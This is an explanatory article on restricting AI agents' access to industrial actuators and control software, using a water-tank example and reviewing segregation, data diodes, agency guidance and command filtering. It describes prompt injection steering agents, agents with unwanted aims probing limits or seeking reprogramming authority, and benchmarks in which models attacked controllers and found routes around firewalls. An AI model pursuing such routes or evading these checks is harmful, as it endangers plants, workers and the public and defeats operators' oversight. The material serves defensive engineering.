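# Restricting an AI agent's access to physical actuators and to its own control software

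## How an AI agent comes to control a physical machine

An AI agent is software in which a model, now usually a large language model, chooses actions, carries them out through other programs and receives feedback from the results. When one of those programs controls a valve, a robot arm or a laboratory heater, the agent's output has physical effects. The agent can then do harm by sending the machine a bad command, or by changing the software that limits its commands so that the limits no longer hold. To prevent both, engineers use methods that are mostly older than language models, such as dividing networks, filtering commands, checking signatures on software and fitting mechanical stops.

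An actuator is a device that turns a signal into a physical effect, such as a valve, motor, heater or brake. A controller is the computer that drives actuators directly. In industry it is usually a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small computer built to withstand factory conditions. Operational technology (OT) means the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment. Control software here means everything that determines what an agent may do and how equipment carries out the agent's commands, from the agent's own program and permission files to the controller's firmware.

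### The path of one order

Suppose a water tank has a capacity of 10 m³. Its inlet valve admits 1 m³ a minute when fully open and proportionally less when partly open, and its outlet is shut. If the tank starts with V₀ cubic metres and the valve stands at an opening u between 0 and 1, then after t minutes it holds V₀ + ut cubic metres. If it starts at 6 m³ with the valve fully open, it fills in four minutes and then spills 1 m³ a minute. An agent commands the valve by specifying either a target water level or an opening. The controller's program has one limit, which shuts the valve whenever the tank holds 9 m³ or more, whatever the agent has ordered.

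Suppose an operator asks the agent to bring the tank from 6 to 8 m³. The model produces a tool call, which is structured text containing a function's name and the value 8. The agent program, the ordinary code around the model, finds this request in the model's output and runs the matching function, which sends a message across the plant's network to write 8 into the controller's memory. López-Morales, Rubio-Medrano and colleagues (2024) point out in *SoK*, a review of research on PLC security, that many of the protocols that carry such messages lack strong security features by design. A controller that does not check the sender will store the 8 whether it came from the agent, an operator's panel or a stranger's laptop.

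The controller processes the number in its scan cycle, a loop that it repeats for as long as it runs. *SoK* (Sun, Mera and colleagues, 2020), an earlier review of attacks on control programs, divides the cycle into three steps. The controller reads its sensors and saves the values in a table, executes its program on those values, and sends the results to the physical process. In the tank, the program finds a level of 6 and a target of 8 and sets the output to "open". An output module converts this to an electrical signal and the valve turns. Some cycles later the level reads 8, and the same program sets the output to "closed". Meanwhile, the agent program fetches the level from time to time along the same path and adds it to the model's input, so the model's information about the tank is a line of text.

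A scan cycle takes milliseconds and should take the same time on every pass. López-Morales and colleagues explain that if it runs long, a watchdog timer puts the controller into a fault mode. With a 10-millisecond cycle, a fully open valve lets in about a sixth of a litre between readings. If an agent regulated the level itself and took 30 seconds over each decision, the same valve would let in 500 litres in that time.

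This is one reason to divide the work between a language model and a conventional controller, which is the organising principle of *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026), a survey of such systems. The model supervises, adjusting goals and constraints every few seconds or minutes, while the controller does the fast work. The controller holds the last value it received until the model sends a new one, even if a call to the model fails. With a target of 8 m³ this is harmless, since the valve closes at 8 m³ anyway. But if the last command was "fully open", the water runs until the 9 m³ limit stops it.

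AI control of machines is further along in laboratories and robotics than in industrial plants. Du and Chan describe robots in which a model turns images and instructions into motor actions, and systems that write logic for industrial controllers. A language-model agent operates instruments in a trapped-ion physics laboratory. In critical infrastructure, language models typically run on business networks rather than near the controllers, according to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and allied agencies.

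### Read, command and reprogramming authority

The order for 8 m³ changed a parameter, which is a number that the controller's program uses, but it did not change the program's logic, which includes the rule that shuts the valve at 9 m³. NIST, the US standards institute, makes the same distinction in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), where a controller calculates its output from a measurement using a control algorithm and a set point, or target value. MITRE, an American non-profit, also separates the two in its public list of attack techniques. Its entry *Modify Parameter* (2020) gives the example of a program that runs a motor for a stated number of seconds, where an intruder can change the number without changing the program. *Modify Program* (2021) covers adding or changing the program's instructions.

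Three kinds of authority follow from this:

- Read authority is the power to see a machine's state, here the level and the position of the valve.
- Command authority is the power to order the machine to act, within whatever its program accepts.
- Reprogramming authority is the power to change the software that governs the machine. For an agent this includes the agent's own program and permission files as well as the logic in the controller.

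On this division, a model that writes controller logic for a plant takes part in reprogramming, even if it never opens a valve.

Escalation means gaining more authority than was granted, and one way to do this is to change the controller's operating mode. MITRE's *Change Operating Mode* (2020) describes how a PLC in "run" mode executes its program and refuses a new one, while "program" mode permits changes. On many controllers an engineer selects the mode with a physical key switch, but software can often select it too, and a "remote" setting allows this. An agent that can send the controller a mode change is therefore restricted to command authority in name only. PLC-Blaster, a worm that spreads between controllers, relies on changing the mode. It stops the program on its target, copies itself across and starts the controller again, without anyone touching the machine.

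Escalation can also result from carelessly granted access. Operators normally work through a human-machine interface (HMI), a panel or screen. NIST describes HMIs as tools that operators and engineers use to configure control algorithms as well as set points, so an HMI account may carry more than the command authority one would expect. Whoever gives an agent an operator's account should therefore check what that account can do on the particular system, because the job title attached to it is a poor guide.

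Reprogramming authority matters most because it includes control over the limits on command. Someone with command authority can do no more harm than the worst command the software allows, but someone with reprogramming authority can change which commands it allows. With command authority alone, the worst anyone can do to the tank is fill it to 9 m³. If someone raises both the program's limit and the target to 12 m³, the valve never closes, because the tank holds only 10 m³. Correcting a bad target ends its damage, but an altered program can keep turning good targets into bad outputs after the intruder has left. MITRE accordingly lists program modification under "persistence".

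MITRE records that in 2026 attackers used default credentials to get into internet-reachable controllers at American water utilities and altered their logic. The federal advisory *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes related attacks in which intruders went further. According to Mondaq's legal news summary, *Rising Cyberattacks On U.S. Water Infrastructure* (2026), they disabled shutdown and alarm logic and manipulated the data on operators' screens, which created unsafe conditions without any warning to staff. Reprogramming had therefore corrupted read authority as well. A July update to the advisory added guidance on detecting malicious changes in reusable code modules, which a program can call from several places.

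The argument assumes that the limits on command provide some protection. If C already contains dangerous commands, an attacker doesn't need to reprogram anything. FrostyGoop, malware that attacked heating controllers in Lviv, Ukraine, wrote false values to the controllers' registers, and the repair took two days, according to MITRE. An intact program can also produce unsafe output. Sun and colleagues include attacks that feed crafted inputs to unchanged code. If the tank's level sensor keeps reporting 6 m³, the rule about 9 m³ never takes effect.

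### Where a bad command comes from

One reason the controller may receive a target of 12 m³ is that the model has made a mistake, such as using the wrong unit or confusing this tank with a larger one next to it. Du and Chan treat such mistakes as a disturbance. They write the value that the model supplies as θ = θ* + δ, where θ* is the ideal value and δ the error, and assume that the probability of |δ| exceeding a given size ε is at most β(ε). If the controller's output shifts by at most L units for each unit of change in θ, the error disturbs the output by at most L|δ|. A controller that tolerates such disturbances stays near its intended state, with a deviation that grows with the size of the error. Du and Chan call this a design template rather than a theorem, because each real system must supply its own L and β. They regard the general lack of stability proofs as the central open problem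 of the field.

The bound is of little use when an outsider steers the agent, because the function β describes how often errors of a given size happen by accident, and an attacker chooses the size. Outsiders usually steer an agent by prompt injection, which means placing text in its input that it follows as if its operator had written it. A sentence in a maintenance log or a supplier's e-mail may be enough.

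The agent may also pursue an aim that its operator does not want, even with no outsider involved. For example, if its training rewarded it for never letting a tank run low, filling the tank to the brim would serve that aim, and the 9 m³ rule would be an obstacle.

The controller receives the same message, "12", in each of these cases, and a limit in its logic handles it regardless of origin. The cases differ in what happens after a refusal. A model that made a mistake has no reason to look for a way around the limit, though it may repeat the mistake. A steered agent, or one with an aim of its own, may try one variant after another. A filter that misses one bad command in a thousand works well against accidents, but an agent that makes a thousand independent attempts has about a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through. Such an agent also has a strong reason to seek reprogramming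 authority.

### Least privilege and the reference monitor

The oldest safeguard is the principle of least privilege, under which each user or program holds only the authority its task requires. NIST includes it among its basic recommendations for OT. An agent that only has to hold the tank's level needs to read the level and set a target, but it doesn't need to order valve openings directly or load programs into the controller. Least privilege still leaves the agent with the authority its job requires. An agent that fills tanks must be able to open a valve, so it can also open it at the wrong moment.

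A written grant of access also needs a mechanism to enforce it. The standard account of the requirements for that mechanism comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force on computers shared by people with different security clearances. Earlier defences aimed to keep outsiders away from the machine, but Anderson's panel worried about a user with legitimate access who writes programs and modifies the operating system to bypass or suspend its security controls. An AI agent with valid credentials and an unwanted aim is in much the same position.

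The panel proposed the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by any program to use another program, data or a device against a list of what is authorised. The list can be written as a matrix, with actors in the rows and the things they act on in the columns. The matrix for the tank might look like this:

| | Level reading | Target level | Direct valve opening | Controller program | Agent's permission file |
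|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | read | write | none | none | none |
| Operator | read | write | write | none | none |
| Control engineer | read | write | write | write | none |
| Agent's administrator | read | none | none | none | write |

Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that enforces such a matrix:

- It must always be invoked. If the agent's computer has a second connection to the controller that avoids the check, the check protects nothing. Any program that may skip it becomes part of the security apparatus, and has to meet the same standards as the mechanism itself.
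- It must be tamper-proof. An agent that can edit the matrix holds every authority in it, whatever its own row contains.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case. A short program that compares a number with a limit can pass this test. A second language model that judges the commands of the first cannot, at least with present methods, however well it performs on average.

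The report applied the requirements to a real system, the Honeywell 635 running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which is a kind of reference monitoring. But programs had to call the operating system's supervisor for input and output, and most of the supervisor ran with the memory check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. The supervisor did not meet the requirements for a monitor either. It and its supporting software came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and testers had already broken into it several times. In the panel's view, a system's security remains unknown even if skilled testers find no flaw.

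The concept assumes that the system has correctly identified whoever makes a request, that the hardware works, and that nobody can walk up to the machine, as Anderson acknowledges. It also covers only types of access, such as reading and writing. Permission to write the target level allows a value of 12 as well as 8, so a monitor for physical equipment must also check values. Often it must check the state of the plant too, because a valve opening that is harmless at 3 m³ can be harmful at 9 m³.

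## Network segregation: limiting what the agent can reach

Network segregation divides a network so that only listed machines can exchange traffic. An agent that cannot exchange traffic with the tank's controller cannot operate the valve, whatever its permission file contains. The division is usually enforced by a firewall, a device that joins two parts of a network and forwards only the messages its rules allow. Each message carries the sender's address, the destination's address and a port number, which identifies the service that should receive it. A simple firewall checks these against an allowlist and drops every message that doesn't match.

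Two machines cannot send each other anything directly if the allowlist has no entry joining them, the firewall works, and no other cable or radio link connects them. If 50 office computers and 10 controllers share one undivided network, an intruder on any office computer can contact any controller, which makes 500 possible pairs. If a firewall lets only one supervisory computer reach the controllers, 10 pairs remain.

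An agent may also reach machines indirectly. If an office computer may contact the supervisory computer, anyone who takes over the supervisory computer from there gains its 10 connections. To find out what an agent might reach, an engineer has to follow the chains of permitted links outward from it and check whether an intruder could use each machine to pass messages on.

Segregation also doesn't limit the content of permitted messages, so an order for 12 m³ passes as easily as one for 8. Many industrial protocols use the same port for readings, commands and new programs, so a rule meant to let the agent read the level may also let it change the target or replace the controller's program. Segregation can block all three together, but allowing one without the others over a shared connection requires gateway filtering, in which a device examines the content of messages.

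### Levels, zones and conduits

Engineers usually describe a plant's network with the Purdue model, which ranks equipment by its distance from the physical process. The guidance that CISA and allied agencies published in December 2025 lists the levels together with typical uses of AI at each. The tank's equipment fits in as follows:

| Level | Equipment | In the tank example | Typical use of AI |
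|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Level sensor, inlet valve | Source of training data |
| 1 | Local controllers | PLC with the 9 m³ rule | Small predictive models, for instance to detect anomalies |
| 2 | Local supervision | Operator's screen | Early signs of equipment faults |
| 3 | Site-wide supervision | Archive of past level readings | Maintenance forecasts, advice to operators |
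| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Office computers, e-mail | Language models and agents, often working on exported data |

The Purdue model assigns equipment to levels, but a plant still has to decide which machines may communicate. IEC 62443, the international series of standards on industrial automation security, groups equipment with similar security needs into zones and defines controlled communication paths between them, called conduits. Two tanks may both have equipment at levels 0 and 1 but belong to different zones. An agent with a conduit to only one of them then has no path to the other, which dividing the network by level alone would not ensure.

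A buffer network, or demilitarised zone (DMZ), often sits between the office and plant networks, so that neither connects directly to the other. The plant sends its level readings to a server in the buffer, and the agent on the office network reads the copy there. If the agent also has to give orders, it sends them to a broker, a program in the buffer that checks the sender's identity and then opens its own connection to the plant. An intruder who controls the agent would also have to take over the broker to reach anything the broker doesn't ordinarily contact. The broker also gives the operator a single place to record the agent's traffic and cut it off.

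### One-way links

A firewall is a computer that relies on rules, which people can get wrong or change. A data diode uses hardware to let data flow only one way, out of the plant. Usually, one optical fibre connects a light source on the plant's side to a light detector on the other side. The receiving side has nothing that could send light back, so no stolen password or software fault can produce a signal in the other direction. *How to Apply the NCSC/CISA 2026 Guidance*, by Waterfall Security, which sells one-way gateways, claims that these gateways greatly reduce the risk even to obsolete equipment that nobody can patch. The physics supports this for the link itself, but a diode doesn't block signals sent over another link.

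Most network protocols require the receiver to confirm what it has received, but a diode has no return path for the confirmation. A computer on the plant's side therefore has to confirm receipt in the receiver's place, and another on the far side has to rebuild the data. The sender can't detect when a message is lost on the way, so designers repeat messages or add redundant data.

If the diode only lets data out of the plant, the tank agent can only advise. It receives the level, 6 m³, and recommends a target of 8 m³ on an operator's screen in the office. Someone in the plant then enters the number. An attacker who steers the agent by prompt injection can change the recommendation but can't move the valve without that person's help. The remaining path is through the operator, which is less secure than the fibre because someone who has accepted a hundred sound recommendations may enter the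 next one without thinking about it.

The direction of the data diode matters because one pointing into the plant would let every command in, even though it would keep the plant's data from leaking out.

The agent's information also goes out of date between updates. If the plant sends out the tank level every five minutes, a fully open valve can add 5 m³, half the tank, before the next update. The agent can still give useful advice about tomorrow's filling schedule despite this delay, but not about when to shut the valve.

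### What the agencies recommend

In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and its partners favour designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI system. They want to avoid the persistent inbound access that the system would need to query the plant on demand. Where data must reach business networks, they recommend one-way transfer and audited staging buffers, which are intermediate stores whose contents someone checks. Their worked example is a predictive maintenance system that has read-only access to plant data and produces recommendations.

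They are much less specific about control. They advise operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, citing safety and delay, and warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. Any new connection should run through the plant's existing DMZ or jump host, a secured computer that remote users must log in to first. They also think that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. This advice would still allow an agent to set the tank's target under supervision, but it does not specify how many orders one supervisor can usefully examine or what should happen to an order that nobody examines in time.

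The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) led the next joint document, *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, published in January 2026. It covers all connections to a plant, whether or not AI is involved, and offers its principles as goals rather than minimum requirements. Its main addition is that every connection should start inside the plant and go outward, so that the plant's boundary has no ports open to incoming connections. Outsiders who need access, such as a supplier's engineers, should go through a broker in a DMZ.

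Unlike a diode, an outbound connection also lets replies travel into the plant. Suppose the agent program runs on a computer beside the tank while its model runs in a provider's data centre. The program sends the level out and receives a tool call in reply, such as "set target to 12". Every connection began inside the plant, as the NCSC recommends, but the model outside still controls the valve. A firewall that checks only which side opened the connection will not block these commands. CISA advises asking suppliers whether an AI product can run on the premises, without continuous access to the internet or the supplier's cloud, and this advice therefore matters for control as well as privacy.

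The NCSC also recommends just-in-time access, where a connection is enabled only while someone needs it. A maintenance link that is open for two hours a week exposes the system to intruders for about 1 percent of the time that a permanent link would. This helps with an agent that checks the tank's settings on Monday mornings, but not with one that adjusts the target all day, because that agent needs the link all day.

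Before approving any connection, the owner should also ask whether it makes the plant depend on an outside service, which would make the plant harder to isolate in an emergency. The last of the NCSC's principles is to have a plan for such isolation, and *Secure connectivity for operational technology*, a summary by the law firm Alston & Bird, advises companies to confirm that they can isolate sites, applications and services. For the tank, someone should test isolation by disconnecting the agent. The controller will keep following the agent's last order, and the owner of a plant without a limit like the 9 m³ rule should find this out before an emergency.

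The two documents on zero trust start from a different assumption, that a machine's position in the network is no reason to trust it. The system instead checks each request against the requester's identity, the context and the risk. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with the US departments of War, Energy and State and the FBI, tells owners to assume that an intruder is already inside. It says traditional perimeter defences are no longer sufficient, partly because office and plant often share user accounts, so a password stolen in the office also works in the plant. Segregation remains part of the design, and ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, lists defining zones and conduits among the guide's priorities.

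Much plant equipment cannot take part in such checks. Controllers stay in service for decades, and many use insecure protocols and keep few logs. The April guide says it is neither reasonable nor feasible to apply office methods wholesale to OT. In October 2026 the US National Security Agency issued its own sheet for owners of national security systems, defence networks and defence suppliers. According to ExecutiveGov, the sheet calls for continuously verifying users, devices, workflows and communications, and describes adversaries who use AI to automate reconnaissance and develop attacks faster.

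For the tank agent, zero trust mainly limits how far a compromise spreads. If an intruder steals the agent's credentials and tries them on the neighbouring tank, the request should fail its check. But if a sentence in a maintenance log misleads the real agent into ordering 12 m³ for its own tank, the agent will still pass an identity check. Context checks might catch the order if someone has defined what an ordinary order for this tank looks like.

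### Intruders on permitted paths

The Ukrainian grid attack of December 2015 shows that a network boundary gives little protection against an intruder who uses an approved route. The intruders used stolen credentials to connect through the remote access systems of three regional distributors, then opened circuit breakers with the tools that staff used, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. They also corrupted the software of gateways in the substations, which code signing is intended to prevent. The identification of remote users failed first. A firewall rule that admits remote operators also admits anyone with an operator's credentials, because the traffic looks the same.

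An AI agent with an operator's account can reach physical equipment by the same route as an intruder with stolen credentials. Network segregation can still limit what the agent reaches, for example to the controls for one tank rather than the circuit breakers for a whole region.

The network's actual boundary may also differ from the one on the diagram. The NCSC gives the example of an unsecured radio link inside a plant, which may be missing from every diagram but is still an edge of the network. In several cases in 2026, AI agents under test reached systems outside the environments meant to contain them.

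### What agents did with a reachable controller

An agent may be able to reach a controller because segregation fails or because an owner connects it on purpose. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how much an agent can then do, using four commercial PLCs. Each real controller exchanged sensor values and commands with computer simulations of four physical processes. Agents built on five families of language models made 240 attempts, an average of three for each combination of model, controller and process. The attempts took 118 hours of controller time, or about half an hour each.

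Each agent worked in an isolated computing environment with general programming tools and public software libraries for industrial protocols. It received the controller's network address, a description of the process, a harmful physical objective and limited feedback on the process's state. It did not receive the controller's protocol or program, or the list matching stored values to pumps and valves, and had to work these out by experiment.

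A program scored each attempt by fixed rules, using network traffic, controller records and the simulated process, and ignored the agent's account of its success. It distinguished six stages: finding the controller's service, reading valid data, writing any value, writing a value that takes part in controlling the process, causing a lasting warning condition, and sustaining the full objective for a longer period. Separating these stages matters because a controller may accept a value that has no effect, or its program may overwrite the value on the next scan.

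Zhou and colleagues report three of the figures below, and the five attempts in the second row follow by subtraction:

| Where the attempt ended | Attempts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before a valid reading | 98 | 40.8% |
| After a valid reading, before a write that affects control of the process | 5 | 2.1% |
| After such a write, without sustaining the objective | 62 | 25.8% |
| Objective sustained | 75 | 31.3% |

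Each of the 16 pairings of controller and process had at least one successful attack. The most telling result for segregation is that, of the 142 attempts that obtained a valid reading from these controllers, 137 also changed a value that mattered to the process. An owner who opens a path to a PLC "just for monitoring" should therefore assume that the path also carries commands, unless something on it blocks them.

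Most of the failures occurred because the agent did not know enough about the particular controller. An owner who connects an agent for useful work gives it the missing information, namely the protocol and the list of values. Of the attempts that obtained a valid reading, 53 percent sustained the objective. This is only a rough guide to how often a well-informed agent would succeed, because these attempts may have involved the stronger models or the easier controllers.

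Feedback also helped. After a write that affected the process, agents with a more detailed view of it reached the objective in 64.0 percent of cases, compared with 44.2 percent for the others. Sending data out of the plant can therefore be risky. A diode blocks commands on its own link, but the readings it exports could help an attacker who has found another way in. CISA similarly warns that a central store of operational data lets attackers plan a more targeted physical effect.

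PLCBench left out the initial break-in and started every attempt with the controller already reachable, so it does not measure segregation itself. Its rules barred agents from managing the controller. The results therefore concern command authority, and an agent with reprogramming authority might do better. The agents were also told to cause harm, so their success rate shows ability but does not estimate how often an agent with an ordinary task would cause harm.

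### Booz Allen's laboratory test

The American consulting and defence firm Booz Allen Hamilton tested the route from a plant's outer boundary to its equipment, which PLCBench left out. The firm published its study on 6 October 2026, according to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026), a Greek trade press report. The firm's isolated laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia, imitated a factory, with business, intermediate and production zones. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set in its lab* (2026) describes hundreds of office and industrial devices there, including real controllers, a motor drive, a robot arm and a SCADA platform, the software operators use to monitor and control a plant.

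The firm used two advanced models, which it did not name. It gave them the subnetwork boundaries and, according to InfoCom, some general directions, but no source code or engineering documents. The models needed human approval before exploiting a vulnerability or doing anything with a physical effect. Under these rules, they achieved all eight of the firm's objectives. In one test, a model went from breaching the outer boundary to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In another, a model gained administrator rights over the robot arm and moved it.

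Firewalls, network zones and security software on individual computers delayed some actions and blocked others. One controller at first rejected a stop command, and in one run a setting that reserved a motor for local control prevented a remote start. Help Net Security reports that the models often changed method or found another route. They relied mostly on the devices' own protocols and on default passwords, so much of their success depended on available protections not being switched on.

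The SCADA test shows how much a single indirect route can expose. One gateway held open, already authenticated connections to 14 industrial devices, including every programmable controller the model had identified. A firewall between the office and each controller would have made no difference, because the gateway was on the allowlist for all 14 devices. An intruder there could send commands and change what operators saw on their screens. Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running*, an opinion article, points out that the model inferred this ability to deceive operators, and that the test did not show a real operator being deceived by false measurements. Separate gateways for separate zones would have exposed fewer devices to a single takeover, but would have meant more equipment to maintain.

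Booz Allen chose both the environment and the objectives, and Eurasia Review notes that only independent replication could show how widely the results apply. The eight completed objectives show how far the models can get, but not how often they succeed over repeated attempts, which PLCBench measures. The firm also has a commercial interest in the subject. ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen* describes a product the firm sells to divert AI attackers into decoys, and reports the firm's claim that coordinated defences cut such attackers' success by more than 95 percent in its own tests. The 16-minute figure is still plausible, since the techniques were ordinary. It weakens the case for just-in-time access, because a link that is open for two hours leaves time for several intrusions of that length.

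There is less evidence from real attacks. Help Net Security describes a May 2026 report by the industrial security firm Dragos on an attacker who used commercial AI, mostly Anthropic's Claude, to map the networks of several Mexican government organisations. The AI identified a management interface in the water sector as a route towards OT. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems, but the account doesn't establish whether a boundary stopped the attack or the attacker simply went no further. Attackers also disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states over the six months to October, causing flooding and loss of pressure, but nobody has publicly attributed those incidents to AI.

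### Whether a useful agent can do without a connection

Strict segregation makes an agent impractical for work that requires frequent adjustments. With a diode in place, a person has to enter the agent's recommended targets by hand. This is manageable for one tank, but if the agent revises the targets of 20 tanks every five minutes, someone has to enter 240 numbers an hour, one every 15 seconds, and will soon stop checking whether each one is sensible. A plant that needs this work done will eventually install a connection that bypasses the diode.

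Much of the work that companies want from AI in a plant requires no inward connection to the plant's network. Maintenance forecasts, fault detection and planning need only readings from the plant and a person to act on the result. Before anyone adds a connection, the NCSC asks for a written business case that states its purpose and which risks are acceptable. An owner who writes one may find that the agent was going to receive command authority only because the supplier's standard installation includes it.

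If the agent must control equipment, the owner can cut its links to the outside world. For example, if the model behind a tank agent runs on the premises and receives only sensor readings and requests from known operators, outsiders have few ways to feed it misleading text. The owner then can't use models that providers run only in their own data centres, and updates are harder. Isolation also doesn't prevent the agent from making mistakes or pursuing an aim of its own. Some plants could accept these drawbacks in exchange for protection from outside attackers.

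Most owners will probably want something in between, with the agent on one side of a DMZ, a broker inside the DMZ, and one permitted path to one controller. A compromised agent then threatens one tank instead of every machine in the plant, which greatly reduces the possible harm for a modest loss of convenience. The path still has to carry target levels, so the agent can still send a harmful one.

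## Gateway filtering: limiting which commands get through

A gateway is a device or program that every command must pass through and that can block it. If the agent can reach the tank's controller only through a gateway, the gateway can forward an order for 8 m³ and drop one for 12 m³. It can do this because, unlike a simple firewall, it checks what each message tells the machine to do. Gateways made for language-model agents apply similar checks earlier, to the agent's tool calls.

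A gateway applies a rule F(c, s, x), which returns "allow" or "refuse" for a command c from sender s when the machine is in state x. Anderson's matrix of permissions is a simple case that ignores the value in the command and the machine's state. If every command passes through the gateway, and the gateway computes F correctly from accurate inputs, then no refused command reaches the machine. The filter guarantees nothing about allowed commands.

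### Six checks on one command

Engineers can build F from separate checks, so that it forwards a command only if the command passes all of them. The table orders the checks by how much information they need. The last row covers the case where the agent may also open the valve for a stated time.

| Check | Information needed | Rule for the tank | Example of a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Identity or address of the sender | Only the agent and the operator's panel may send commands | An order from an office laptop |
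| Message type | The protocol's list of operations | The agent may read and write values, but not load programs | A new control program |
| Target | Which stored value controls what | The agent may write only to this tank | An order to the neighbouring tank |
| Value range | Limits of the equipment | Target between 2 and 9 m³ | A target of 12 m³ |
| Rate of change | Earlier commands and their times | The target may move by at most 3 m³ in 10 minutes | A jump from 3 to 8 m³ |
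| Current state | Live measurements and a way to predict the result | The predicted level must not exceed 9 m³ | Five minutes of full flow from 7 m³ |

Checking a command's sender, message type, target and range requires only the message and a fixed list, so a short program can do it and engineers can test that program thoroughly. A rate check also requires a record of earlier commands. It can slow a harmful change but not prevent it, since an agent can still raise the target value from 3 to 9 m³ in two steps ten minutes apart. The delay gives an operator ten minutes to notice, and the range check still limits the final value.

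### Filtering Modbus

Modbus, a common industrial protocol, shows what a gateway can read in a message. It was designed in 1979 for one company's controllers, and many kinds of industrial device now use it (Graham, Ahlers and O'Meara, *Impact of FrostyGoop ICS Malware on Connected OT Systems*, report by the security firm Dragos, 2024). A device stores its inputs, outputs and settings in numbered memory locations called holding registers. Each request contains a register address and a function code, which identifies the operation. A write request also contains the new value. Code 3 reads registers, code 6 writes to one, and code 16 writes to several.

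Suppose register 40 of the tank's controller holds the target level in tenths of a cubic metre. A command to set the target to 8 m³ then has function code 6, address 40 and value 80. A gateway that checks each of these numbers against its allowlist can let a monitoring program read the level while refusing every write, even though both use the same port. In the PLCBench experiments, where agents contacted controllers directly, nearly every attempt that obtained a valid reading also changed an important value.

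The sender is harder to check because basic Modbus has no authentication, as Trout, which sells gateways for industrial networks, notes in *FrostyGoop. A calmer look at the Lviv incident*. A gateway can compare the sender's network address with a list, but every program on the agent's computer shares that address, and an intruder elsewhere may be able to forge it. It is better to make the sender log in to the gateway over an authenticated connection and have the gateway send plain Modbus to the controller. The controller still obeys any Modbus message that reaches it, so only the gateway should have a connection to it.

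### Valid commands in Lviv

The FrostyGoop malware could perform only the three Modbus operations just described, which ordinary supervisory software also uses. According to Graham and colleagues, on the night of 22 January 2024 attackers sent Modbus commands from their own computers directly to the controllers of a district heating company in Lviv. The controllers then reported inaccurate measurements, the system ran incorrectly and customers lost their heating. The company had not adequately separated its router, management servers and controllers, and nothing between the attackers and the controllers blocked the commands.

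A sender check would have stopped writes from unfamiliar computers, but it might not have been enough. The attackers had stolen user credentials from the network in the preceding weeks and could perhaps have worked from a permitted server. Checking which registers a command changes could still have helped. A supervisory program has little reason to change how a controller measures temperature in the middle of the night, so a gateway could allow writes to those registers only for maintenance.

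The attackers also replaced the controllers' firmware with an older version that lacked the monitoring functions the company used. A Modbus filter would have blocked this reprogramming only if the firmware was sent over Modbus.

Accounts of the damage differ. Graham and colleagues write that the company heated more than 600 apartment buildings and took almost two days to recover. The Record's *FrostyGoop malware left 600 Ukrainian households without heat this winter* quotes Ukraine's security service, which gave a smaller figure of more than 600 households and said the effects were "quickly neutralized". Trout also relays a critique by SCADASEC, which cites Ukrainian sources for 324 affected heating units and a full recovery after 13 hours. SCADASEC doubts that the devices in question controlled the heating at all, since devices of that make mainly read heat meters. Dragos' statements about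 the malware's role also differ. Graham and colleagues report the firm's assessment that the attackers used FrostyGoop, while Dragos' *How to Protect Against FrostyGoop* calls this likely.

SCADASEC also describes the malware as a generic Modbus client. If so, the case for filtering is stronger, because an attacker needs no special tool when controllers accept commands from anyone. The doubt about the devices' role matters more, because if they only measured heat, blocking writes to them would not have kept the buildings warm.

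### The same command in two states

Suppose the tank agent may open the valve for a stated time and the controller has no 9 m³ rule, so the gateway provides the only limit. The order "open fully for 5 minutes" adds 5 m³. If the tank holds 3 m³, it ends at 8 m³, but if it holds 7 m³, it is full after three minutes and then spills 2 m³. The order is identical in both cases, so a filter without access to the level must allow both or block both, and it will be wrong in one case.

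If the tank holds V cubic metres and an order specifies an opening u for t minutes, the filter should allow the order only if V + ut ≤ 9. This permits up to six minutes of full flow from 3 m³ and up to two minutes from 7 m³. A filter without a reading of V has to assume the highest level at which an order might arrive. If that is 7 m³, it can never allow more than two minutes of full flow at a time, even when the tank is nearly empty.

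The level alone may not be enough either. Suppose two five-minute orders arrive together when the level is 3 m³, and the controller runs them one after the other. Each passes the test, since 3 + 5 = 8, but together they would bring the level to 13 m³. The filter therefore has to count water it has already allowed that has not yet flowed. It must also account for the age of the reading. If the reading is a minutes old and the valve may have been open since, the level could be as high as V + a, and the condition becomes V + a + ut ≤ 9. With a reading two minutes old, the filter refuses the five-minute order even at 3 m³, since 3 + 2 + 5 = 10.

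*The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) calls safety "text-identifiable" if the correct answer to each command is the same in every state. It proves that where this fails, no model, however capable, can decide every case correctly from the text alone. Guessing doesn't help. If a command is safe in one state and unsafe in another, a filter that allows it with probability q is right with probability q in the safe state and 1 − q in the unsafe one. The expected number of correct answers is q + (1 − q) = 1 out of 2, whatever q is.

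They also tested whether language models use the state when they have it. The test had 15 pairs of cases, drawn from a filling station, a mixing tank and a safety door. Both cases in a pair used the same command but required opposite answers. For example, "Open inlet valve for filling" was safe with the tank at 50 percent and unsafe at 96 percent. Each model first received only the command, then also the safety rules, and finally the machine's state as well. The researchers asked each question five times, took the most frequent answer, and counted a pair only if both answers were correct:

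| Model | Command only | With rules | With rules and state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

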